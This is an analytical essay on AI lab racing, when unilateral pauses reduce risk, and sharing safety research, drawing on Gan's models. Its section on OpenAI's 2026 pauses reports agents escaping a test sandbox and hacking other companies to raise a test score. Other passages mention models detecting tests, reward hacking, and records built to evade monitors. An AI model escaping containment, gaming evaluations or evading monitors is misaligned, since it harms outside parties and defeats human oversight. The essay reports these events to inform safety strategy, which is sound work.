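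Racing labs depart so far from the common rule because of the prize and because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. If arriving early no longer helped a lab win, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. When Gan instead removed the neglected danger first, by making each lab count the hazard from its own research in full, the risk fell to 33%, which left 39% of the gap due to the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. Labs race so fast because the two causes multiply each other. Each lab counts only a third of the benefit of a delay, which triples the effect of the prize.

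### Do labs race harder in a faster takeoff?

Gan then changed how long takeoff would last at a 50% research share, while keeping κ at 0.075:

| Takeoff at 50% research | Research share labs choose | Actual takeoff when racing | Risk when racing | Takeoff under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 9.8% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 65 months | 7.9% |
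| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 3.8% |

Labs race harder when takeoff is short. When it lasts 9 or 12 months, they put everything except the fixed 5% for safety into capability research. When takeoff is long, they put less than the original 50% into capability research.

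This difference comes from the value of a month, not from the prize. A month's head start improves a lab's odds by the same amount in every row, so the hurdle stays at 8.3%. Gan sets the total risk at full speed to 75% in every case, so a shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, and a month's delay exposes a lab to more of it. In a nine-month takeoff, the extra exposure subtracts 6.4% instead of 2.6%, while the extra safety knowledge still adds about 11%. At a 50% research share, a month is then worth only 4.6%, well below the hurdle, so labs speed up. In a 36-month takeoff, it is worth 10.4%, so they slow down.

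Fixing the total risk at 75% separates the effect of the takeoff's length from the effect of its danger. But it also implies that a month with an AI of a given ability is more dangerous if labs reached that ability quickly. This might be true if hasty labs overlook faults, but Gan's model already accounts for the safety knowledge they miss.

In Gan's model, a faster takeoff makes labs race harder only if it also makes delay less useful. The effect disappears if a month with an AI of a given ability is equally dangerous however quickly labs reached it. Suppose better research methods cut takeoff at a 50% research share from 18 months to nine, and nothing else about the danger changes. The risk of taking only nine months would be higher, about 89%, because labs would have had less time to learn about safety. But the labs could still choose any of their earlier arrival dates, with the same risks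 and the same odds of winning. Under Gan's equations, they would therefore still choose to arrive after 18 months, and would need only about 7% of their computing power for research.

A month's head start might be worth more in a fast takeoff, which may give labs a stronger reason to race. With κ at 0.075, a lab's odds double with every nine months of head start. If the odds instead rose in proportion to how much more capable the leader's AI was, they would double as often as capability did. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, κ would be about 0.19 and the hurdle about 20%. At a doubling time of half a month, the hurdle would be about 139%. The value of a month in Gan's examples is always far below that, so every lab would race as fast as it could.

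This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary commercial competition, where some customers stay with a product even when a better one appears. It is more relevant to a contest for power, where a large gap in capability might decide who wins.

### How much do the results depend on the inputs?

Gan's assumptions that racing labs take 18 months and that the risk is 75% are illustrative numbers from the AI Futures Project's planning example. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend 50% on research and chose κ to produce that share. The model's results are the changes from this starting point, such as what happens under a common rule or when the prize shrinks.

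The assumed danger matters most. When Gan lowered the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, the value of a month at a 50% research share fell to 1.7%, or from 33 times the common rule's hurdle to 6.9 times. A common rule would then cut the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize would explain 44% of that gap on average, so at this level of danger labs would race mainly because they ignore the risk they create for others.

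At still lower risks, labs don't need a prize to race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the value of a month would be 0.63%. That is below the 0.75% hurdle labs would have without a prize, so they would spend more than 50% on research just to get their money sooner. In Gan's model, the value of a month falls in proportion to total hazard, so a risk of about 4% would bring it down to 0.25%. Even a common rule would then let labs keep to the full 18-month pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two firms that can change their speed at any time, also finds that low hazard sustains racing.

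This explains some of the disagreement about racing. Two people who put the risk at 4% and 75% could agree on everything else in the model, and only the second would want labs to slow down. But the 4% figure reflects only the labs' interests. A catastrophe would also harm billions of people who own no share in a lab, which is a reason to slow down at lower risks. Those people might also benefit from getting powerful AI sooner, so the best trade-off for everyone isn't obvious.

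Gan also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during takeoff. Racing labs that use 95% of their computing power for capability research would have nothing to sell, and few investors would accept that for long. Counting this revenue would probably make labs race less hard, except perhaps in a takeoff short enough for them to cover their expenses from savings.

The other big simplification is that each lab chooses one research share at the start and keeps it. Real labs could go fast early, when the danger is low, and slow down near the end. In Gan's main example, three-quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff, so a well-timed delay might achieve much more than a permanently lower share.

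### When is racing a mistake even for a selfish lab?

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't necessarily the best selfish strategy just because many people are building AI quickly. In Grace's analogy, rival cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents, so seeing one city do it is a poor reason for another to join in.

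Whether a selfish lab should join in depends heavily on how bad it would be to come second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out a simple game between two players, which can be used to work out when racing pays. A player that holds back and wins always gets a safe AI, while one that races and wins gets a safe AI 85% of the time. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Suppose the players are equally capable, and one that races against a cautious rival wins 70% of the time. Its best move is then:

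| Winner's advantage (W) | Best move for a selfish player |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.26 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |
| From about 0.26 to 0.53 | Do whatever the rival does |
| Above about 0.53 | Race, whatever the rival does |

In the middle range, neither lab wants to race unless it expects the other to. The commercial record suggests that W has been fairly low so far, since OpenAI lost its lead but is still a huge company, as is Anthropic. A fast takeoff could raise W a lot. It could also make racing more effective, which would lower the value of W at which racing becomes a lab's best move.

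Gan's model gives similar conditions. If the prize were a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing labs would use about 8% of their computing power for research instead of 50%. With only two labs, they would use 11%. Racing also becomes less attractive if safety knowledge grows so quickly that a month's delay removes a lot of danger. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

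The hurdle also depends on a lab's position in the race. Gan's three labs are level, and that is when an extra month of head start most improves a lab's chance of winning. A lab that already had a 90% chance would gain much less from another month, and its hurdle would be about 2.4% instead of 8.3%. A lab with only a 10% chance would have a hurdle of about 5.4%. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes full precautions once it is far enough ahead. The usual argument for racing, that a big lead lets a lab be careful later, has some support. But the lab has to get that lead first, while its rivals try to do the same.

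A selfish lab should not race if it thinks its rival's AI would be much safer than its own, because a catastrophe would destroy the lab's business whoever caused it. In Tan's example, when both AIs have a 50% chance of being safe, the lab's expected payoff is 1.5 higher if it deploys first. If the rival's AI had a 70% chance and the lab's own still had 50%, the lab's expected payoff would be 0.5 higher if it let the rival win.

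Labs tend to believe their own AI is safer than their rivals', which gives them an extra reason to race. If a lab thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 40%, the advantage of deploying first grows from 1.5 to 2.5. The harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out, so the worse the lab thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it wants to deploy first. Tan argues that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified racing by claiming that their own company would handle AI more safely than its rivals, though at most one of them can be right.

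## When does a pause by one lab reduce risk?

A lab that pauses alone makes its own AI safer, but its rivals keep going and one of them may take the lead. The pause reduces overall risk if the safety gain outweighs the danger from whoever gets ahead. This is most likely when the lab is clearly ahead, or when it stops for a few days or weeks to fix a known fault. A long pause by a lab with no lead reduces risk much less, and can increase it if the rivals are far more careless.

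### A lead is a budget of months

A lab three months ahead of its nearest rival can stop capability work for three months and still be first, but it can only do this once. If it pauses for two months early in takeoff, it has one month of lead left for the end, when its AI is far more dangerous.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds this budget into a model of a single lab. The takeoff works as in Gan's racing model, but a deadline replaces the rivals. The lab must reach each level of capability no more than a set number of months late. The limit covers intermediate levels because a lab that falls far behind halfway through gives a rival the chance to overtake it, even if it later finishes on time.

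Gan limits a pause to 12 months, the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American labs stopped frontier development. But that estimate applies to the American industry as a whole. A single American lab's nearest rival is usually another American lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, so neither has much of a lead to use for a pause.

A lab's lead may also shrink if the lab waits to use it. As Kokotajlo realised in 2021, a lead made up of secret ideas gets shorter in calendar time when everyone's research speeds up. A three-month lead at the start of takeoff could become a one-week lead near the end. That week might be as useful as the three months, but only if safety research has sped up too.

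### What does a pause buy, and what does it cost?

A paused lab stops training stronger, untested models while its safety researchers keep learning. In Gan's main example, a paused lab that shifts the 50% of its computing power it was using for capability research to safety learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers instead, it learns half as fast as usual.

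A lab's existing models remain dangerous while it pauses. The lab may also lose its lead, along with some of its revenue and influence over governments and other labs. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a responsible leading lab, discusses an extreme case in which the lab lets itself be overtaken and devotes itself entirely to safety research for whoever wins. This would show governments that the lab was serious. Competitors might not use its methods, though the summary warns that this is a convenient belief for a lab. The sacrifice is also very unlikely, according to the summary, because chief executives will push to stay ahead.

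Suppose that the first lab to finish takeoff determines what happens to everyone. A pause then reduces risk if:

chance of still winning × cut in the lab's own risk > chance of winning lost × (rival's risk − lab's original risk)

In the earlier example of two labs whose AIs both carried a 10% risk, waiting three months cut one lab's risk to 6% and its chance of winning from 60% to 40%. The left side is 40% of 4 percentage points, or 1.6 points. The right side is zero because the rival's AI is no more dangerous than the lab's was, so the pause cuts total risk by 1.6 points. If the rival's AI had a 20% risk, the right side would be 20% of 10 points, or 2 points, and the pause would raise total risk by 0.4 points. The pause breaks even if the rival's AI has an 18% risk.

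A pause shorter than the lab's lead barely changes its chance of winning, so the right side is close to zero however careless the rival is. Without a lead, the decision depends on how dangerous the lab thinks its rivals are, and labs tend to think their rivals are more dangerous than themselves.

### What happens when one of three labs slows down?

Gan's racing model shows how much one lab can achieve when its rivals are free to respond. Three level labs start with 50% of their computing power in capability research and a 75% chance of catastrophe. One lab then commits to a lower share, and the others choose whatever suits them best:

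| One lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow | One lab's share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The top row uses the share that a common rule would set. A lab that adopts this share alone achieves 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every lab.

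The rivals slow down a little because each would lose more in a catastrophe. With one competitor effectively gone, each of the other two expects to win about half the time instead of a third. But under Gan's equations, if the prize were worth less than a lab's ordinary business, the rivals would speed up when a competitor dropped out.

Most of the benefit comes from the lab's own restraint. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%. Even if they had gone up to the 95% maximum, it would have been about 68%, still below the original 75%. In this model, a lab can't raise the risk by slowing down on its own, because every lab's AI is assumed to add its own danger and the rivals' AI is assumed to be no worse than the lab's.

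Slowing down would still leave the lab worse off. It would finish takeoff about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1% chance of winning the prize. Its expected earnings would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's would roughly double, since the rivals would be more likely both to survive and to win. Because this slowdown is permanent, unlike a pause, its effect is about the most that one of three evenly matched labs could achieve by holding back.

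### Should a lab pause early or late?

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late in takeoff. Each extra month is worth more then, because going too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. The group objects to holding research at a fixed share of computing power because most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak.

In Gan's single-lab model, it is usually better to pause early. The model values a month's pause like this:

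danger removed = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of keeping the current model in use

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, in which a 75% risk corresponds to 1.386. If the lab moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety, the value of a month is:

- at the start of takeoff: 0.186 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.26
- at month 15, halfway through the capability gain: 0.186 × 1.04 − 0.053 = 0.14

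In an 18-month takeoff, a quarter of the danger has passed by month 15, so there is less left for new knowledge to reduce. Keeping the current model is also much more dangerous by then. After month 16.7, a pause adds more danger than it removes.

This calculation assumes that safety research is as productive with weak models as with strong ones, and that everything a lab learns still applies to later models. Both assumptions favour an early pause. Gan therefore tested a 12-month pause under less favourable ones:

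| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the lab starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

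Waiting helps noticeably only in the last row, and then by just three points.

Few labs could sustain a 12-month pause, however, and the case for delaying a pause is stronger when the pause is short. Under the same equations, a three-month pause at month 15 would remove as much danger as one at the start if safety research had become about twice as productive by then. That seems plausible given how well Anthropic's models did on the safety problem IFP described, though that problem had a clear score to improve. A 12-month pause at month 15 could never match one at the start, however productive safety research became, because too much of the danger would already have passed.

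The draft plan behind *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends one late pause for a lab that is one to 12 months ahead. The lab keeps improving its AI until the AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. The lab then pauses and uses most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy enough to be given the work. It saves the rest of the lead so that the AI doesn't have to rush the next stage.

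The plan allows for exceptions. A lab should stop sooner if it might lose control of its AI before reaching that point, or if its lead is big enough for two pauses. It might also slow down early if its security is so bad that rivals make most of their progress by stealing from it, because its slowdown would slow them too. It could continue for longer if it could reliably control smarter AI and needed that AI's help to finish the safety research. The summary still calls an AI takeover arguably the most likely outcome, because a year or less is so little time.

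*Planning for extreme AI risks* gives similar advice to an imaginary lab called Magma. Magma should expand its capabilities aggressively until AI makes its software research more than three times as fast, while its safety staff mostly prepare for what comes next. It should choose only after that point between continuing with automated safety research, seeking a long pause with others, and shutting itself down. METR estimates about a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, with threefold at the top of its range. The two measures aren't identical, but a lab following this plan today might soon have to make that choice.

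A late pause is hard to time in a fast takeoff. In Gan's example, the second half of the capability gain takes only three months, so if a lab needed six weeks to notice and agree to stop, half of that time would already have passed. Just before the end, keeping the current model in use for another month would carry a risk of more than 40%, even without further training. A lab could avoid much of that danger by shutting the model down as well as halting training. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if a lab catches its AI trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, slowing down helps, but the lab should mainly withdraw the model until it has a good fix. The lab would then lose the model's help with safety research, which was the main reason for pausing late.

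### Would a pause make the later takeoff faster?

The best-known objection to pausing is that it creates an overhang. If labs stop training while factories keep making chips, the labs will have far more computing power when they resume. They could then jump straight to a much larger model, skipping the intermediate ones that would have revealed its faults. On this view, a pause replaces a slow takeoff now with a faster and more dangerous one later.

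This was one of Sam Altman's reasons in 2023 for preferring an early start and a slow takeoff. Another, given in the essay's text in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, was that short timelines seemed to make coordination easier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a ban on large training runs would directly create an overhang, and that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Both points favour starting early, unless the extra years of preparation are worth more than a slower takeoff.

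Under Gan's assumptions, a lab's computing power would quadruple during a year's pause, making research twice as fast at any given capability. If the lab paused for the first 12 months and then returned to full speed, its takeoff would last 11 months instead of 18. It would finish at about month 23, only five months later than if it had never paused.

That shorter takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous. Gan calculates that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk by 4.7 points even if the lab learned nothing about safety, because the lab would spend less time with each dangerous model. The same pause would raise the risk if it began in about month 13 or later. Gan assumes that a jump between two levels of capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about overhangs usually think the faster jump is worse, and nobody has good evidence either way.

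A lab could also use some of its extra chips for safety research instead of going faster. After a year's pause, it could follow its original path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give much of the rest to safety. It is much more likely to do this if no rival is close behind.

Altman's later decisions fit badly with the 2023 argument for starting early. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* points out that someone who wants fewer spare chips shouldn't try to have many more made, and its author later noted that OpenAI had signed computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. OpenAI could fairly reply that only unused chips create an overhang. But the more chips there are, the more any later pause would leave unused, so the same argument now counts against ever pausing.

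Progress in software makes the chip overhang less important. If training algorithms get 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimated, and chips provide four times as much computing power, a lab that didn't pause would have the equivalent of ten times as much computing power after a year. A lab that stopped all capability research would have only the fourfold gain from chips. On a logarithmic scale, it would recover about 60% of the lost progress when it resumed, and the rest would be a real delay. That delay may be shorter if staff keep thinking of improvements during the pause or if, as the AI Futures Project warns, labs prepare training data to use when it ends.

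Unused software ideas can be an overhang too. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, which labs can reach with more money, better chips or better software. If labs get there mainly by spending more, many easy software improvements remain for AI to find during takeoff, and labs have more chips to run AI researchers on. In the model, takeoff's maximum speed roughly doubled when investment grew three times as fast beforehand, and pausing software research had a similar effect. This weakens the overhang argument as well as the case for pauses, because it suggests that racing to buy chips makes takeoff faster. The numbers are only illustrative, and one commenter objected that the model understates the benefits of spending early, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

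The overhang argument is mostly about pauses by the whole industry. When one lab stops, its rivals go on training bigger models, so the frontier keeps advancing instead of stalling and then jumping. Extra chips mainly help the paused lab catch up. Under Gan's equations, a lab level with its rivals that paused for the first three months of an 18-month takeoff would finish about one month late. If it paused for three months at month 15, it would finish 2.6 months late. Early pauses therefore set a lab back much less, provided it can still afford new chips and no rival does anything irreversible while it is behind.

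### What have labs promised to do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened their promises to pause. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, with an exception for extreme emergencies. Version 3, from February 2026, no longer includes a general promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

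OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is relaxing them, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These exceptions make more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival's chatbot already helps people make weapons, a second one that does so may add little danger. But a misaligned AI at one lab doesn't make a misaligned AI at another any safer. In Gan's model of loss of control, a careless rival gives a lab less to protect but doesn't reduce the danger the lab itself adds.

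OpenAI's charter (2018) goes further than a pause. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause in 2023 as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

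OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This would solve the main problem with a unilateral pause, because the lab that stopped would make the winner safer instead of just falling behind. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values, and it has kept competing with Anthropic even though some forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The charter's example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, may also come too late in a fast takeoff, when two labs can be so close that neither knows which is about to succeed.

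OpenAI now argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, rather than any single lab or company, should decide the pace of AI. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that employees of several labs have said competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. On 21 July, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had then hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier development.

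Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It is unclear whether this was the same pause or a second one. Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

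According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether they can get out. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

These repairs were useful, but the summer's pause evidently hadn't fixed the problem, since another model got online in September. Around the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

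The pauses probably did OpenAI little harm. It released GPT-6 Astra within about two months of disclosing the breach, and when its revenue stalled in the autumn, insiders blamed a disappointing later model. If three labs are level, then using Gan's value for a head start, an 11-day pause lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 32.7%. Even if the rivals' AI were ten percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe than the lab's own, the pause would reduce overall risk as long as it made the lab's AI at least 0.2 points less likely to cause one. Fixing a hole that has already let a model out should easily achieve that.

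### How much of its lead should a lab spend?

A longer pause has to achieve more, and how much it can achieve depends on the lab's position. Gan's equations give these chances of catastrophe for a lab that pauses at the start of takeoff, moves its capability research computing to safety, and then follows its original path:

| Length of pause | Lab far ahead of its rivals | One of three level labs |
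|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 68% | 73% |
| 3 months | 55% | 70% |
| 6 months | 37% | 66% |
| 12 months | 15% | 62% |

The middle column assumes only the leader's AI is dangerous, perhaps because the leader will finish early enough to protect everyone from its rivals' AIs. The last column assumes the rivals ignore the pause and cause two-thirds of the original danger. Under these assumptions, a one-year pause by a lab that is level with its rivals reduces risk less than a three-month pause by a clear leader.

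The figures are almost the same for a nine-month takeoff with the same total danger, because they depend mostly on how many months the lab spends learning. But a pause leaves the lab much further behind a rival that was level with it, because the rival advances more each month when capability is doubling quickly.

If takeoff lasts years, a lab that is level with its rivals can take several short pauses, ideally early on, because its growing supply of chips will help it catch up. A leading lab with a year to spare should also start pausing early, since a long pause near the end would miss too much of the danger. In both cases, the lab should put the freed computing power into safety research, because most of the benefit of pausing comes from what it learns.

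In a fast takeoff, a lab with a lead of a few months should probably save it for one late pause, if AI is by then making safety research much more productive. The lab should decide beforehand what will make it stop, because it may have only weeks to act. The hardest case is a fast takeoff in which the lab has no lead, because a long pause would let a rival win the race while removing only a small part of the danger. The lab should then stop only for faults it can fix quickly, or when it believes its own AI is at least as dangerous as its rivals'.

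A discontinuous jump in capabilities would make a late pause hard to time, even for a lab with a long lead. If the next model might be far more capable than the trend suggests, the lab can't count on a warning before the dangerous stage begins. It would have to use some of its lead to pause before training that model, and risk pausing too soon.

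## When should a lab share its safety research?

Sharing safety research can make rival labs' AI safer, which pausing does not. A lab usually gains by sharing a safety method, because a catastrophe at a rival would harm the lab too. The main exception is a method that also helps rivals build more capable AI. Sharing such a method hurts a lab more in a fast takeoff, when a small lead is worth more. Rivals also need time to adopt a method, so a lab that expects a fast takeoff should share what it can before takeoff begins.

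### Four things a lab can share

A lab can share its safety methods, meaning its ways of training, testing and monitoring AI. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic described a system for blocking jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, experts attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that worked on everything.

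A lab can also share evaluation results and reports of incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment. Capability findings are discoveries about how to make AI more powerful, such as a better training method. Sharing a model's weights lets other people study the model and remove its safeguards, and the lab can't take the weights back if it later finds a fault.

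Methods for safety and capability often overlap. In 2022, Anthropic published a method for training an assistant to be helpful and harmless using human feedback. Rivals could use it to make their products safer or just better.

### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argues that openness can be good or bad depending on what developers are open about. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly good to him, provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get more objective feedback on what their AI can do than on whether it is safe, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily. Outsiders may therefore improve safety work more than they improve capability work.

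Bostrom worries about openness in algorithms and code because it brings competitors closer together. Suppose a lab has a working AI but needs another six months to build and test its controls. If several rivals have nearly the same AI, the lab can't take those six months without losing its lead, and at least one of them may go ahead without controls. The lab would have the same problem if its safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

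Openness about what AI can already do, rather than how it does it, helps governments and the public prepare but may also intensify the race. Bostrom favours openness about a lab's goals, because labs have less reason to cut corners if they expect to benefit from a rival's success. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that expectation would lower the labs' enmity and make them more cautious.

Bostrom also considers a lab that publishes its science early and becomes secretive near the end. The lab loses little by publishing early, since most of the ideas would have spread by then anyway. But a lab that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't made a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

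### Why would a lab help its rivals?

A selfish lab has a good reason to make its rivals' AI safer if an accident at any lab would ruin them all. In Gan's main example, three equally advanced labs each cause a third of the total danger, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Suppose one lab finds a method that makes any AI a fifth less hazardous. The risk falls to about 73% if only that lab uses the method, and to 67% if all three do.

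If the method does nothing for capabilities, sharing it costs the lab very little. If it also speeds up the rivals, the lab has to weigh the extra safety against a lower chance of winning and the danger of rivals arriving sooner. The table shows how big a speed-up it could tolerate, with everything else in Gan's model unchanged:

| Head start that doubles a lab's odds of winning | Sharing stops paying if it speeds up each rival by more than |
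|---|---|
| 9 months, as in Gan's main example | 2.6 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.7 months |
| Half a month | 11 days |

A safety method that doesn't help capabilities is worth sharing at any takeoff speed. One that helps capabilities slightly could be worth sharing in a slow takeoff but do more harm than good if shared in a fast one.

Sharing can also help a lab recruit. Bostrom points out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and copy its practices to compete for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

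Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for a leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy depends on rivals having time to lose recruits, notice why and change their practices. That could happen over several years, but is unlikely in a three-month takeoff.

A lab might also want its methods to become the industry standard, since it already knows how to use them and its rivals would have to bear similar costs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

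### What could go wrong?

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. For example, Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, but a rival might use a similar system of AI researchers to improve capabilities. Anthropic could reduce this danger by publishing the safety results and keeping the system private.

Some safety information also helps attackers. A collection of successful jailbreaks lets other labs fix their models, but it lets criminals break models that nobody has fixed. In such cases a lab can share the information with other developers but not with the public.

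Labs may also end up training later models on published research. In a January 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model on documents that discussed reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) but didn't demonstrate it, and the model became more likely to cheat. Labs can filter such documents out of their training data, but only if they know about the problem.

Bostrom warns that AIs built from the same designs may share the same flaws. Sharing safety methods could create a similar problem. If every lab relied on one monitoring system, an AI that learned to evade it at one company might be able to evade it everywhere. Labs should therefore share each method along with tests that expose its weaknesses. Anthropic did something similar in May 2026 when it published SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of records of AI behaviour designed to evade current monitors.

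### Why does takeoff speed matter?

Suppose rivals need six months to test a new safety method and build it into their models. Gan's equations give the share of takeoff's total danger that would still lie ahead when they finished:

| Length of takeoff | Published at the start | Published halfway through | Published three-quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 86% | 0% | 0% |
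| 18 months | 97% | 76% | 0% |
| 36 months | 99% | 93% | 68% |

A lab that discovers a method fairly late in a three-year takeoff can still help its rivals by sharing it, but in a nine-month takeoff the rivals would have to start work on it within the first three months to finish in time.

AI might shorten the delay. If AI does most of a lab's coding, the lab may be able to add a new monitoring system in days. But people still have to decide whether they trust the method, and lawyers may have to agree on what the labs can exchange.

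Labs can take a long time to set up a way of sharing safety information. When AI companies launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, they asked it to create secure ways to do this. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and the Forum reported the first year's results in February 2026. The 20 months before the agreement were already longer than the AI Futures Project's 18-month example of takeoff. Now that the agreement exists, the next exchange should be much quicker, but companies outside it would have to start from the beginning.

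A method also has to work on models its inventors have never seen. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour. Three months later it released a second version, partly because models could sometimes detect that they were being tested. A tool that needs updating after three months at today's pace may not stay useful for long when capabilities are doubling every few weeks.

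Methods that work on many kinds of model are the best ones to share before a fast takeoff. Anthropic's "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it has learned, also worked on models that had learned those behaviours in very different ways. This is encouraging, but a much more capable model might differ from today's models in ways that researchers can't test yet.

Bostrom considers the possibility that a lab can design part of an AI's controls only once the rest of the AI is nearly finished. If so, nobody will have time to share that part in a fast takeoff, and the leading lab will need a long enough lead to pause and invent it.

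Takeoff speed also affects which labs should share with which. In a slow takeoff, several labs may build dangerous AI at about the same time, so each needs the others' safety methods. In a fast takeoff with a clear leader, the leader's AI matters most. A lab that has fallen behind can do more good by giving its methods to the leader, and it has little advantage left to lose.

### What if labs published all their capability research?

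Gan examines an extreme policy in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once. Gan calls this "open source", although labs need not release their weights. With no secrets, all the labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead.

Sharing discoveries removes both reasons for labs to race so fast in the model. A lab can no longer improve its odds of winning, because any discovery speeds up its rivals equally. With three labs, a lab's extra research also adds as much danger as before but brings its own arrival forward only a third as much, because the shared frontier depends on everyone's research. Each lab then has no more reason to hurry than the industry as a whole.

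The outcome is therefore the same as under the common rule, with the chance of catastrophe falling from 75% to 6%.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who expects openness to make the race tighter. But Bostrom assumes that labs are close together and can still pull ahead, while in Gan's model no lab can ever pull ahead. A little openness could help rivals catch up and make the race worse, even if complete openness would end it.

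Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does. With Gan's value for a head start, a lab three months ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 39% chance of winning instead of 33%. Labs might also keep some research private, and the most valuable discoveries would be the most tempting to hide. Finally, published findings would reach foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model. Chinese labs would get the algorithms that help keep American labs ahead.

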